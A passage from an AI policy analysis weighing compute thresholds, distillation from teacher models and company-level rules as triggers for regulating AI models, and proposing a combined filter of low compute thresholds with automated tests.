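Ball would not base any lasting rule on compute thresholds. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more start-ups each year until lawmakers raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold exempts small models with abilities that once required a large one. He pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. He did accept compute as a rough way to identify what the four largest companies would train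 over the next couple of years.

Distillation makes this dilemma worse, because a small model can catch up as soon as it has access to a suitable teacher. Ball's proposal to regulate companies instead doesn't resolve it for small developers. He also thinks governments should put more effort into institutions that can cope with widely available AI than into controlling its development. Such preparation may be the only measure that still works after the release of a student model that anyone can download.

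Erben and colleagues recommend keeping compute thresholds and reviewing them regularly, but using them to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability over time. They consider compute the best measure available before deployment, though they accept that its link to ability has weakened. On this view, a threshold has not failed if it misses a student two years behind the frontier. The view is harder to defend if the most advanced models are no longer the ones that took the most compute, which McCandlish's statement suggests may sometimes happen.

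Epoch AI takes a middle position and would still use compute to choose which models to examine, alongside benchmarks and tests by experts. Neither Ball's objections nor the evidence on student models rules out this more modest use.

### Combining the triggers

A combined rule could start with a low compute filter and place only light duties on the models above it. For example, every developer of a model above 10^24 operations might have to name any teacher it used and run a short set of automated tests. By the estimate above, this would apply to at least 250 models by the end of 2028. The computing for the tests would cost perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars for each model of moderate size. Only models that did well in a dangerous area would go on to expert evaluation and the full duties. In Europe, the Commission already has a legal basis for that last step because it can designate models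 below the threshold.

Gemma 3 27B would pass this filter on its own training. The two fine-tuned students would pass it only if the count included their base model's pre-training, as the European count does. But including pre-training would also bring in tens of thousands of modified versions of open models, most of them harmless. A regulator could exempt modified versions from reporting and test the most widely downloaded ones itself, since it needs no permission to download open weights. Models that perform far better than expected for their declared compute are also obvious candidates for testing.

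A company-level rule would work well beside this filter. Large laboratories would assess all their students, including those below 10^24 operations, and the regulator could concentrate its own testing on small developers. A small company could still distil a strong model and publish the student's weights before anyone has tested it. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring anyone who deliberately trains on a stronger model's outputs to run a short test before release. A small company could afford the test, but developers would be testing their own models, and those most eager to avoid the duties could make little effort to bring out the model's abilities.
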